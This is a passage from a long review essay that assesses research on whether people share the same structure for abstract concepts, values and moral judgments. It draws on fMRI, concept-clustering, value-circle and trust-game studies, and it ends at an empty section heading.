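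Mazurchuk and colleagues think abstract words draw on social and emotional experience, just as concrete words draw on the senses. They scored each noun by subtracting its social and emotional ratings from its ratings for vision, sound and handling. The brain map for this score correlated at 0.91 with the map for concreteness. If everyone processes social and emotional meaning in roughly the same brain areas, abstract words could evoke quite similar activity in different people.

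A third study, *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual* (Botch and Finn, 2024), tested whether disagreement about abstract words is stable, using scans of 45 people who had listened to four stories in one session. For each person, Botch and Finn estimated one activity pattern for the most abstract nouns in each story and another for the most concrete. They then tried to identify each person by checking whether their pattern in one story was more like their own pattern in another story than like anyone else's. Averaged over brain regions, this identified 14% of people from concrete nouns and 6.4% from abstract nouns, compared with 2.2% by chance.

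The patterns for abstract nouns varied more between people, but they also varied more within the same person. Botch and Finn conclude that the extra variation comes less from personal meanings than from a general instability in how the brain represents abstractness. They point out that Wang and Bi did not test whether their participants were consistent over time.

Some of the instability in their own study may come from comparing different words, because the stories contained different abstract nouns. The researchers also denoised the data with a shared response model, which can discard signal specific to each person.

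| | Wang and Bi | Botch and Finn | Mazurchuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 45 | 44, 44 and 23 |
| Words | 90 nouns | 374 nouns, heard in stories | 806 nouns |
| What they compared | Rated relations between words, and activity for each word | Activity for abstract or concrete nouns as a class | Activity for each word |
| Agreement between people | Lower for abstract words | Lower for abstract words | Higher for abstract words |
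| Test of consistency within a person | None | Across stories in one session | Used to select some brain regions |

One possible reason for the conflict is that agreement about activity is not the same as agreement about geometry. Suppose a region has three voxels, and the first responds strongly to any word with social meaning:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0) |
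| Freedom | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 2, 0) |
| Loyalty | (10, 0, 2) | (10, 0, 1) |

For each word, the two people's patterns correlate at 0.99 or more. But fairness is closer to freedom for the first person and closer to loyalty for the second, and the distances between the three words correlate at −0.16 across the two people. Abstract words could therefore evoke very similar activity in people who relate them to each other quite differently. This would reconcile Mazurchuk and colleagues' results with Wang and Bi's ratings, but not with Wang and Bi's finding that there is also more disagreement in brain activity.

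Differences in response strength could explain that part. Suppose the variance in activity for a word has 4 units that everyone shares, 1 that is personal and 5 of noise. Agreement between people is then 4/10, or 0.4. If another word evokes a response twice as strong, the shared variance rises to 16 and the personal variance to 4, while the noise stays at 5. Agreement rises to 16/25, or 0.64, although the ratio of personal to shared variance is unchanged. Botch and Finn cite earlier studies in which concrete words evoked stronger responses. Rating familiarity might instead strengthen responses to abstract words in the default mode network, and the two studies would then get opposite results even if the meanings did not differ in how personal they are.

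The choice of words may also matter. "Effect" and "loyalty" are both abstract, but only loyalty has much social content. If Mazurchuk and colleagues are right, people should agree more about words like loyalty than about words like effect. However, *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, the optimal transport study, found the largest differences between people in regions that represent social information. Researchers could test the prediction by rating abstract words for social content and analysing those with high and low ratings separately.

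In this research, even a word's abstractness score is a group average. Botch and Finn, for example, took their concreteness scores from ratings by at least 25 other people per word. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers who study abstract concepts, warns that such published ratings hide individual differences.

Mazurchuk and colleagues have the stronger evidence on brain activity, because they used far more words and found the same result in three experiments. But Wang and Bi's study is the only one of the three that measured how people relate words to each other, which is what a value geometry records. Their finding would be more convincing if the same people had rated the words again later. Most of the dispute could be resolved by an experiment that scans and questions the same people twice about the same words, then compares both their brain activity and the distances between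 words.

### Hidden variety in everyday concepts

Judgments of concrete things can also vary a good deal. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare either animals or politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single target, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and answered each question twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

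The researchers report an average agreement of 50% between people and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The figure is hard to interpret because it can't be a simple rate of agreement. When a question has two possible answers, random pairs in a large group must agree at least about half the time, yet the reported agreement was as low as 33% for some concepts. The 50% therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the 88%.

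Their main analysis sorts people into groups that seem to share a concept, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Before the answers are taken into account, if *n* people have already been sorted, the next person has probability *x*/(*n* + 1) of joining a group of *x* people and 1/(*n* + 1) of starting a new group. This favours a few large groups, and the model balances that preference against how well the groups explain the answers. To avoid mistaking noise for disagreement, the researchers set the noise level so that members of the same group would agree 88% of the time, as often as people agreed with themselves.

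With about 100 people per concept, the model found 5 to 13 versions of each animal and 9 to 19 of each politician. Two randomly chosen people had a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a version of an animal concept, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the model found similar numbers of versions.

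A sample may miss rare versions, so Marti and colleagues used ecologists' method for estimating the number of unseen species. The estimate depends on how many groups contain only one or two people. In the method's simplest form, if 100 people fall into ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is 10 + (99/100) × 4²/(2 × 2), or about 14. Using a refined form of this formula, they conclude that at least ten to thirty versions of common nouns exist in the population.

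These counts depend on the assumption that people fall into distinct types. If people varied smoothly, the model would still divide them into groups, and the number of groups would mean little. Participants also answered the repeated questions in the same session, so they may have remembered some of their answers. The evidence that people differ by more than noise is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of versions.

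Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they guessed about two thirds. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think most people agreed with them. If the same is true of values, people's guesses about whether others see loyalty as they do would be unreliable.

### What people share

Most researchers in this field also find a substantial common geometry. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that, according to several studies, people largely share the neural representation of what they see. *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* used recordings from electrodes inside the brains of a large group of epilepsy patients, which are much more precise than fMRI, and found that the relations between activity patterns in high-level visual areas were consistent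 from person to person.

Shared relations can also solve the problem that limited the decoders trained on other people. In *What Makes Different People's Representations Alike*, Raizada and Connolly used other people's data to decode which of eight stimuli a person was seeing. They achieved high accuracy by using the similarities between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves.

People share much, but not all, of how their brains organise concepts. In *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex*, participants saw 200 stimuli, and a single component accounted for 76% of the variance in a table of similarities between participants' representational geometries. The researchers called this moderate consistency. Some of the remaining variance is presumably noise, because the estimate came from one presentation of each stimulus.

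People's brains also share some structure in how they represent abstract concepts. *Measuring Abstract Concepts using fMRI* identified three dimensions underlying brain responses to 28 abstract concepts: how much a concept is represented verbally, whether it is internal or external to the person, and whether it has social content. The same dimensions appeared in native speakers of English and of Mandarin. People could still weight these dimensions differently, as in INDSCAL.

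## Do people organise values in the same way?

Schwartz drew his value circle from correlations across people but explained it by conflicts within each person. A pattern across people may not hold within each of them, as the typing example showed, so the circle needs separate evidence from individuals.

Evidence about how a person organises values can take several forms. A person might give neighbouring values similar importance, come to care more about both over time, or see them as similar in meaning. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) argue in *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states* that these kinds of structure need different interpretations.

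Evidence on how values change over time favours the circle. *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood* (Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch, 2022) cites studies in which values on one side of the circle became more important to people while those on the opposite side tended to become less important. Most other research on individuals looks at how people prioritise values at a single moment.

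### People and values on one map

Unfolding analysis places people and values as points in the same space, with each person close to the values they consider important. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, explain how it works. They first subtract each rating from the top of the scale. On a six-point scale, a value rated 6 then has a dissimilarity of 0 from the person, and a value rated 1 has a dissimilarity of 5. A computer searches for the positions that minimize

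Σ (*dₚᵥ* − *b* × *δₚᵥ*)²

over all people *p* and values *v*, where *δₚᵥ* is the dissimilarity, *dₚᵥ* is the distance on the map and *b* is a positive scaling factor.

Suppose a map has stimulation at (0, 0), achievement at (3, 0), security at (3, 4) and benevolence at (0, 4). The values that conflict in Schwartz's theory are at opposite corners of this rectangle. Four people rate the values:

| | Stimulation | Achievement | Security | Benevolence |
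|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, at (0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tom, at (3, 4) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Lena, at (1.5, 2) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Omar, no exact position | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Mia, Tom and Lena have very different priorities, but a single arrangement of the values fits all three exactly. Omar doesn't fit, because he would have to be in two opposite corners at once. He may have answered carelessly, or he may see no conflict between excitement and safety.

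The method doesn't assume that the values form a circle or come in any particular order. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz first applied it to five samples: 327 British psychology students, 69 other students in Britain, a representative sample of 2,261 British residents, 151 adults in the United States and 75 students in Iran. In every sample the values formed a circle, largely in the predicted order, with the people scattered inside it. The model represented most individuals well.

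A circle can also appear for trivial reasons. Borg and Bardi warn that subtracting the ratings from a very large number always produces a good fit. If we subtracted Mia's ratings from 1,000, her dissimilarities would range from 994 to 999. A map with her at the centre of a circle of values would then fit almost perfectly, and the same would be true for anyone else, whatever their ratings. The original analysis used ratings centred on each person's mean, which makes it less obvious what number to subtract them from. But Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with uncentred ratings and the smallest suitable number, the top of the scale, and still found the circle.

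The uncentred ratings needed a third dimension, because people also differ in how important they consider values in general. In the five samples, one component that was almost identical to a person's mean rating accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance. Centring removes this component. Borg and Bardi found that it can be meaningful, so centring may hide a real difference between someone with strong values and someone with few.

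Even a perfect fit would not show how a person thinks the values are related. Tom's ratings show that he cares about security much more than stimulation, but not whether he thinks the two conflict. To find out, researchers have to ask him how the values are related.

### Asking people how values are related

In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) reported seven studies of how people organise values, with 1,086 participants in the UK and Brazil. Participants rated how similar values were, sorted them into piles or arranged them in a space. For each task, the researchers combined everyone's answers into one map and used Procrustes alignment to compare it with Schwartz's model. A perfect match (a Procrustes correlation of 1) was impossible in most of the tasks, because the researchers' version of the model put all the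 values in each of Schwartz's four groups (openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence) at a single point.

| Task | People | Procrustes correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 specific values, in pairs | 109 in the UK | 0.86 |
| Rate the similarity of the ten basic values, in pairs | 111 in the UK, 69 in Brazil | 0.89, 0.92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten basic values | 156 in the UK | 0.80 |
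| Compare the 57 values with the four groups | 107 in the UK | 0.68 |
| Place the 57 values on Schwartz's two axes | 167 in the UK, 86 in Brazil | 0.73, 0.72 |
| Sort the 57 values into piles | 129 in the UK | 0.49 |
| Arrange the 57 values on a screen | 152, mostly in the UK | 0.71 |

Some of these figures are more informative than others. Participants read a summary of Schwartz's theory before placing values on the two axes, and comparing values with the ten basic values or the four groups also gave them the theory's categories. The best evidence comes from the tasks that didn't introduce the theory: rating the 16 specific values, sorting values into piles and arranging them on a screen. The correlations for these tasks range from 0.49 to 0.86.

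Pile sorting had the lowest fit because its map had one main dimension instead of two. Self-transcendence and conservation values, such as helpfulness and obedience, were at one end, and openness and self-enhancement values, such as freedom and wealth, were at the other. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the first group concerns how people relate to others and the second concerns personal interests. They add that some people make only a few piles, which may hide finer distinctions.

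The researchers also compared each person's map from the screen arrangement with the model. This is the closest anyone in this literature has come to measuring individual value geometries directly. The fit was statistically significant for 90 of the 152 participants (59%).

With 57 values, the test of whether a person's map fits Schwartz's model is easy to pass. If a person scattered the values at random, the Procrustes correlation would exceed about 0.26 one time in twenty. A map that shares only 7% of its variation with the model could therefore count as a fit, so Coelho and colleagues conclude that the majority reproduced the structure "at least partly". The other 41% did not clearly reproduce even the broad arrangement of the four groups.

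Some of those 62 people may have been careless, since dragging 57 words around a screen is tedious and each person did it only once. In the object study described earlier, people who arranged four pictures at a time produced similar arrangements a week later, but nobody knows whether people would be as consistent with 57 abstract values.

Education was the only characteristic that predicted fit (*r* = 0.28). More educated participants may have thought more about how values relate or understood the words better. Age and value priorities didn't predict fit, although Gollan and Witte had found in 17 European countries that people whose priorities fitted the circle poorly were younger than most and favoured less popular values. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Gollan and Witte measured how people prioritise values rather than how people understand what those values mean.

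How people understand values is related to how they prioritise them, but the two are distinct. The participants who arranged the values on a screen also rated their importance, and the maps from the two tasks had a Procrustes correlation of 0.74. But both maps pool everyone's answers. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation of only −0.26 between how similar people judged pairs of values to be and how differently they rated the importance of those values. A doctor might see wealth and helpfulness as related because one pays for the other, yet care much more about helping.

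### Samples that don't fit the circle

Much of the support for a universal circle comes from multidimensional scaling, which tends to produce circles, according to Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*. Researchers also often judge the resulting maps by eye. Steinmetz and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the correlation between two values has to follow from the angle between them on the circle. In its simplest form, the equation is

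*r* = *a* + *b* cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, values 36 degrees apart should correlate at 0.69, values at right angles at 0.2 and opposite values at −0.4. The values don't have to be evenly spaced.

Steinmetz and colleagues gathered 318 tables of correlations, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries, and sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns. Only three clusters fitted the equation well and roughly matched the predicted order. Two others, including one made up of Eastern European surveys, clearly did not. In those two, the values lay closer to a single line, with universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition and security at one end and the other five values at the other. The pile-sorting task showed much the same division between social and personal values.

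Culture may not be the only reason for the poor fit, because the samples also differed in age and in the questionnaire they answered, and both can affect correlations. A poor fit across a sample also does not show that its members organise values differently from people elsewhere, since correlations across people depend on who takes part.

Daniel and colleagues asked 4,615 children aged 6 to 12 in 12 countries to sort 20 pictures of people acting on different values by how important each value was to the child. An unfolding analysis arranged the values in a circle, and this map fitted the real data better than shuffled data. The researchers then measured how far each child's priorities departed from the circle for their sample. The fit was best at about age 9 or 10, though the effect of age was small.

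Differences between countries accounted for only 3.3% of the variation in fit, so almost all of it was between children in the same country. Some of this variation must be noise, because children do not always answer consistently. In *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2017), 329 Australian children repeatedly chose the value most like them from sets of five animations, with each value appearing five times. Among the 10- to 12-year-olds, 80% chose the same value at least four times, compared with 40% of the five-year-olds.

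But by age 9 or 10, fitting the circle poorly seems to be partly a lasting characteristic of the child, not just noise. Daniel and colleagues also followed 629 Polish children for two years. How badly a child fitted the circle one year predicted how badly they fitted it the next among children who were 9 or 10 at the start, but not among those who were 7 or 8.

Daniel and colleagues call a good fit "coherence" and suggest that it falls in late childhood because children's priorities are changing. A child who has begun to value independence may still value safety. This explanation is plausible, but a poor fit isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. Coelho and colleagues give the example of general practitioners, who presumably need to value both achievement and benevolence to do well. Their priorities would depart from the circle even though the two values support each other in their work.

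### Types of people within countries

To see how people's priorities vary within and between countries, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, analysed the answers of 61,299 people in 33 countries to 21 questions about values. They used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar answers. It ignored nationality and found six types:

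| Share of Europeans | Openness to change or conservation | Self-transcendence or self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | Little preference | Little preference |
| 23% | Moderate preference for conservation | Moderate preference for self-transcendence |
| 15% | Weak preference for conservation | Strongest preference for self-transcendence |
| 10% | Moderate preference for openness | Strong preference for self-transcendence |
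| 9% | Strongest preference for conservation | Strong preference for self-transcendence |
| 5% | Moderate preference for openness | Weak preference for self-enhancement |

In each of the first five types, which together make up 95% of the population, the average member puts self-transcendence above self-enhancement, though only slightly in the largest type. Europeans are much more divided over openness and conservation. Based on the shares in the table, there is only a 24% chance that two randomly chosen Europeans belong to the same type.

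All six types were present in every country, so a French person and a Russian may have more similar priorities than two French people. The proportions differed between countries. The type with the strongest preference for self-transcendence made up 36% of the French sample and 4% of the Russian one. This type and the one that combines self-transcendence with openness together made up 45% of people in the Nordic countries and 12% in post-communist countries.

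The number of types may mean little if people vary smoothly, as with the number of versions of everyday concepts in Marti and colleagues' work. The largest type may also include people who simply avoid the ends of the rating scale. Magun and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the type, since its members still rate some values above others.

Latent class analysis assumes that answers are unrelated within each type, so it attributes every correlation in the whole population to differences between types. If half the people in a country rated freedom and creativity 6 and security 2, and the other half rated freedom and creativity 2 and security 6, freedom and creativity would correlate perfectly even if nobody saw a connection between them.

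### Is it valid to average a country's values?

Researchers usually describe a country's values by averaging its residents' scores. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, argue that this is psychometrically unsound. Before averaging scores across the questions on a test, a psychologist checks that people who score highly on one question tend to score highly on the others, because otherwise the questions may not measure the same thing. Averaging across a country's residents treats them like questions on a test, but researchers don't usually check that the residents' value profiles agree.

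Schwartz's own theory implies that many profiles will not agree. Witte and colleagues used the circle to work out how ten ideal types of people would rank the values, one type for each value. The conformity type ranks conformity first and the values opposite it last. Its ranking correlates at −0.94 with that of the hedonism type. A population made up equally of these two types would have the following average ranks:

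| Value | Conformity type | Hedonism type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Tradition | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Security | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Power | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Achievement | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Hedonism | 9.5 | 1 | 5.25 |
| Stimulation | 9.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Self-direction | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Universalism | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9 | 6.25 |

The average resident would have almost no priorities, although every actual resident has strong ones.

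As an alternative, Witte and colleagues describe a country by how many people of each type it contains. They correlate each person's scores with the ten ideal rankings and assign the person to the type with the highest correlation, provided it is at least 0.50. Everyone else goes into an eleventh, unclassified group. They then rank the eleven groups by size in each country and compare these rankings between countries.

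They applied this to about 92,000 people in 30 countries, mostly in Europe. In one survey round, 32% of people in Finland belonged to the universalism type, compared with 2% in Lithuania. About 30% of all participants fitted none of the ten types, and the share ranged from 18.7% in Sweden to 54.0% in Israel. Even so, as with the children, nationality explains little about who fits a type. In the 2012 data, differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation in whether a person did.

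The 70% who could be classified probably include many whose priorities don't follow the circle. With ten types, a little over a third of people who answered at random would reach a correlation of 0.50 with at least one. The method also treats someone who barely qualifies for a type the same as someone who matches it exactly. Because the types come from the circle, people with consistent but unusual priorities are grouped with those who answered carelessly.

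Witte and colleagues go too far in calling averages inadmissible. An average correctly measures how important a value is to a population overall, whether or not its members agree. It is a mistake, though, to treat the average as a typical person, or to assume that two countries with the same average have the same mix of people. Counting how many people belong to each type avoids both mistakes, and researchers could report these counts alongside the averages.

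### Moral principles and moral judgments

Differences in general principles also affect how people judge particular cases. *Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence distinctively frame cognitive representations* (Zoh, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines two attitudes linked to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. People who endorse instrumental harm accept harming some people for the greater good. People who endorse impartial beneficence think we should care equally about everyone's welfare, including strangers'.

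Zoh and colleagues applied inter-subject RSA to behavioural data from 254 people and found that participants with similar views on either instrumental harm or impartial beneficence also showed similar patterns of moral judgment and decision-making. A single score for utilitarianism could hide differences in these two attitudes. If one person scores 6 for instrumental harm and 2 for impartial beneficence, and another scores the reverse, both average 4. But the first might approve of sacrificing one person to save five and see no duty to help distant strangers, while the second might hold the opposite views.

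This link is partly unsurprising, since someone who accepts harm for the greater good in principle should often accept it in particular cases. Zoh and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two attitudes work as intuitive theories that shape how people see a moral problem. If so, structure and priorities are not fully independent, because what people care about would also affect which situations seem alike to them. Judgments alone can't establish this, because two people can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

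### How much structure do people share?

Most adults seem to share the broad outline of Schwartz's circle of values. Their priorities mostly follow the circle, and when researchers pool their judgments of meaning, the result is usually similar. The distinction between social and personal values is probably the most widely shared part, since it appears even where the full circle does not. The evidence for the finer arrangement, such as whether security is closer to power or to tradition, is much weaker for individuals.

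Two people's value maps can share an outline and still differ a lot. Like the average of P and Q, the circle can resemble both maps more than they resemble each other. If the distances in each map correlate at 0.6 with those on the circle, and the two maps' departures from the circle are unrelated, the maps correlate with each other at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

People differ more clearly in their priorities, especially over openness and conservation, than in how they organise values. Most of the variation in priorities is within countries. Differences in organisation are harder to measure because Coelho and colleagues had each person arrange the values only once. If the same people arranged them again a few weeks later, researchers could correct for noise and estimate how similar two people's value geometries are.

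## Do brains respond to moral questions differently from person to person?

Brain scans can help reveal when people reach the same moral verdict for different reasons, especially if the experiment separates what people do from why they do it.

### The same choice for different reasons

In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019) scanned 57 students in the Netherlands while they played a trust game. In each round, an investor with ten tokens sent some of them to the student, the experimenter multiplied the amount sent, and the student decided how many tokens to return. The investor believed the multiplier was always four, but the student knew it was sometimes two or six.

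The hidden multiplier separates motives that usually lead to the same choice. Guilt-averse players want to meet the investor's expectations, so they return half of what the investor thinks they received. Inequity-averse players want both sides to end up with the same amount. Greedy players keep everything. The researchers also predicted a fourth type, moral opportunists, who follow whichever of the two moral rules costs them less. If the investor sends all ten tokens, players of each type should return:

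| | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 4 | Multiplier 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt aversion | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Inequity aversion | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Moral opportunism | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Greed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One model covers all four types. It assumes that the player chooses the return that maximizes

*U* = Θ*π* − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ)

Here *π* is the fraction of the multiplied tokens that the player keeps, and Θ is how much the player cares about money. Guilt is the gap between the expected and actual return, divided by the number of tokens the investor thinks the player received, then squared. Inequity is the squared difference between one half and the player's share of all the tokens in the round. Only the smaller of these two penalties counts. A positive Φ pushes the player towards inequity aversion, a negative Φ towards guilt aversion, and a Φ near zero produces opportunism.

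Suppose the investor sends 10 tokens, the multiplier is six and Φ is zero. Returning 20 tokens gives a guilt of 0 and an inequity of (40/60 − 1/2)², or about 0.03. Returning 30 gives an inequity of 0 and a guilt of (10/40)², or about 0.06. The smaller of the two penalties is zero in both cases, so the player returns 20 and keeps the extra 10 tokens.

Van Baar and colleagues estimated Θ and Φ from each player's choices. The model explained 86% of the variance in choices held back for testing. They classified 24 players as inequity-averse, 21 as opportunists, seven as greedy and five as guilt-averse, and found a similar mix in a second sample of 102 people. If every player followed the table exactly, the average returns would be about 10, 18 and 22 tokens, a pattern that doesn't match any of the four strategies.

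The researchers compared the players' brain activity by applying inter-subject RSA to rounds with a multiplier of four, where the three moral strategies lead to much the same choice. In 27 of 200 brain regions, players with similar values of Θ and Φ had more similar activity. Guilt-averse players shared one pattern in the anterior insula, a region involved in emotion, and inequity-averse players shared a different one. Averaging over all 57 players would mix these patterns, and the five guilt-averse players would contribute less than 9% of the average.

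However, the choices in these rounds may have differed slightly. Under the model's formulas, guilt-averse and inequity-averse players should return the same amount only when the investor sends all ten tokens. If the investor sends six, the player has 24 and the investor has kept four. The player would then return 12 to meet the investor's expectations, but 10 to split the tokens equally. The three groups' actual returns did not differ reliably (*p* = 0.084), but a small difference would be hard to detect with only five guilt-averse players.

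The opportunists provide further evidence that the patterns reflect motives. In 19 of the 21, brain activity was closer to the guilt-averse pattern when the multiplier was six and closer to the inequity-averse pattern when it was two, as their choices would suggest. But the switch was partial, since activity in regions specific to guilt aversion leaned towards the guilt-averse pattern in both conditions, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.25. Everyone played in a single session, so it is unclear whether people would use the same strategy in another game or a month later.

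### How brains group moral violations

The trust game covers only one kind of decision. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017), in *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations*, measured something closer to a value geometry. Thirty-nine adults read 48 scenarios about moral violations and 12 neutral ones in the scanner. Half of the violations involved harm, either physical (such as poisoning) or psychological (such as insults). The other half involved purity, either contact with something contaminating (such as drinking human blood) or incest.

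The researchers applied RSA to each small patch of each person's brain to test whether scenarios in the same category produced similar activity patterns. Harm scenarios did so in the precuneus, near the back of the brain, and purity scenarios did so in the left inferior frontal gyrus. Physical and psychological harms produced similar patterns in the same region, whereas the two kinds of purity violation each did so in their own set of regions.

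Judgments from other people showed a similar structure. The researchers asked online participants to rate features of the scenarios, such as how disgusting or weird they were. A clustering algorithm that used these ratings separated incest from contamination almost perfectly but mixed up physical and psychological harms.

Wasserman and colleagues computed a matrix for each participant, but their conclusions concern the average participant. If someone's precuneus responded quite differently to insults and poisonings, the result would barely change. The feature ratings were also averages from other people, so they can't show whether a participant who found a scenario especially disgusting represented it differently. The researchers compared the 14 participants with an autism diagnosis to the other 25 and found no difference in the maps, but groups this small could reveal only a large difference.

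*Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp, Sinnott-Armstrong, Weber and colleagues, 2023) covered more of moral foundations theory. In the study, 64 people judged short descriptions of acts that violated either a moral foundation or only a social convention. Moral violations of all kinds engaged regions that people use to think about other people's minds, but finer patterns across the cortex differed between the foundations.

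Political orientation affected these responses too, as the theory predicts. The sample limits how far this result generalizes. PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023) notes that most participants were young adults affiliated with a university.

### How much does political outlook matter?

The effect of politics on moral brain responses seems to be small. In his dissertation, *Moral Idiosynchrony*, Hopp (2021) used inter-subject RSA on data from what seem to be the same 64 people, minus one who had answered a questionnaire carelessly. For seven kinds of violation in 50 brain regions, he compared similarity in brain activity with similarity in political orientation, empathy, endorsement of each moral foundation and ratings of how wrong the acts were.

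Thirty-four of roughly 3,850 correlations passed his threshold, compared with about four expected by chance. Of those 34, 21 involved participants' own ratings of how wrong an act was, and none involved political orientation. The correlations he highlights for those ratings ranged from −0.20 to −0.31, which accounts for 4% to 10% of the variation in how similar people's brain activity was. The negative sign means that brain activity tended to be more alike among people who judged an act mildly than among those who judged it harshly.

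The participants also watched 22 political advertisements attacking either Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. Democrats and Republicans clearly disagreed about how morally the candidates had behaved. But participants with similar political orientations had more similar brain activity in only one region, in the right prefrontal cortex, and only during the advertisements attacking Clinton. The correlation was 0.12, which explains about 1.4% of the variation.

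Other researchers have found clearer differences with material about a single divisive issue. They use the term "neural polarization" for brain activity that is synchronized among people with similar political views but not among people with different ones. In *Polarized neural responses to political narratives are sensitive to small variations*, Zebarjadi, Kluge and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people as they listened to narratives about immigration in Finland. They found neural polarization even between stronger and slightly weaker supporters of immigration.

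This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hopp's small correlations, because a difference between groups can be reliable but too small to predict how similar any two people's responses will be. Immigration stories may also divide listeners more consistently than a mixture of moral violations does.

How an issue is presented also affects how much brain responses differ between people. *Threat and blame frames in political rhetoric about societal issues* reports that viewers' brain activity was less alike, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex among other regions, when video clips presented an issue in terms of threat or blame than when they presented it neutrally. So the amount of variation between people that researchers find depends partly on the material they choose.

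Such differences don't have to be innate. Yuan Chang Leong, who studied Americans watching videos about immigration, says in PsyPost's *Neuroscience study finds political attitudes can influence how the brain responds* that the differences don't mean liberals and conservatives are "hardwired" to disagree. He thinks people's experiences and the media they consume probably contribute. He expects similar results for issues such as abortion and gun control, which his study didn't cover.

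Political labels may also stand in for traits other than values, since they are related to brain activity during tasks that have little obvious connection to loyalty or fairness. *Functional connectivity signatures of political ideology* reports that a neural network could predict the ideology of 174 young adults from connections between brain regions during standard tasks, including tasks on memory and monetary rewards. *Ideological values are parametrically associated with empathy neural response to vicarious suffering* cites studies in which liberals had stronger activity in the anterior cingulate cortex than conservatives did while deciding whether to press a button or hold back.

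*Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020) linked concern for loyalty, authority and purity to psychological needs, roughly those for certainty and safety, using questionnaires. A difference in brain responses between supporters of different political parties could therefore reflect how people deal with uncertainty, which news they follow or what they value. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure each person's values directly instead of relying on party membership.

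### A shared signature of moral wrongness

There is also good evidence that people's brains have much in common when they make moral judgments. Hopp, Youk and colleagues, in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, looked for a single pattern that tracks how wrong a person thinks an act is, on a scale from 1 to 4. The pattern is a set of weights, one for each voxel. Multiplying the activity in each voxel by its weight and adding up the results gives a predicted wrongness score.

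The researchers trained the signature on 64 people in California and tested it on three other groups. The table shows how strongly its predictions correlated with participants' own ratings.

| Group | People | All participants together | Within each person, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, training group | 64 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| California, second group | 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 or 0.90 |
| Duke University | 27 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
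| Amsterdam | 30 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

The second Californian group has two figures because two of the researchers' tables give different values for it. The training group's figures come from people who were left out of each round of training.

The signature generalized well to new people, scanners and countries. In each group, it distinguished the acts a person rated 4 from those they rated 1 in at least 90% of participants. It did not predict how negative people felt about unpleasant pictures (*r* = 0.04), so it isn't just a measure of bad feelings.

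The correlations within individuals are less impressive than they look. The researchers seem to have averaged each person's brain activity over acts given the same rating, which leaves at most four points per person. High correlations are much easier to get with four averaged points than with dozens of separate acts.

In *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, Chen, Santavirta and colleagues studied moral responses without asking for judgments. At the University of Turku, 96 Finns lay in a brain scanner and watched a 70-minute film about the Finnish Civil War. Another 43 people rated how strongly 20 qualities, such as care, betrayal and authority, were present at each moment. The researchers averaged these ratings and sorted the qualities into four groups, which they called virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. All four were associated with activity in the temporoparietal junction,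 which helps people work out what others are thinking, and in the nearby inferior parietal lobe.

Chen, Santavirta and colleagues conclude that moral inference has a low-dimensional basis in the brain. But the four groups came from the ratings rather than the scans, and they reflect which qualities tended to occur together in one film. If the loyal characters in a film are also kind, loyalty and care will be grouped together. The shared activity might also not be specific to morality, since regions that responded to more of the moral qualities also tended to respond to more of the film's social features.

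People from other Western and Eastern cultures rated some of the clips much as the Finns did. This suggests that people across cultures agree about when a film shows loyalty or betrayal. They may still differ in how much they care about loyalty and in which characters they approve of.

### How a shared signature and individual differences can coexist

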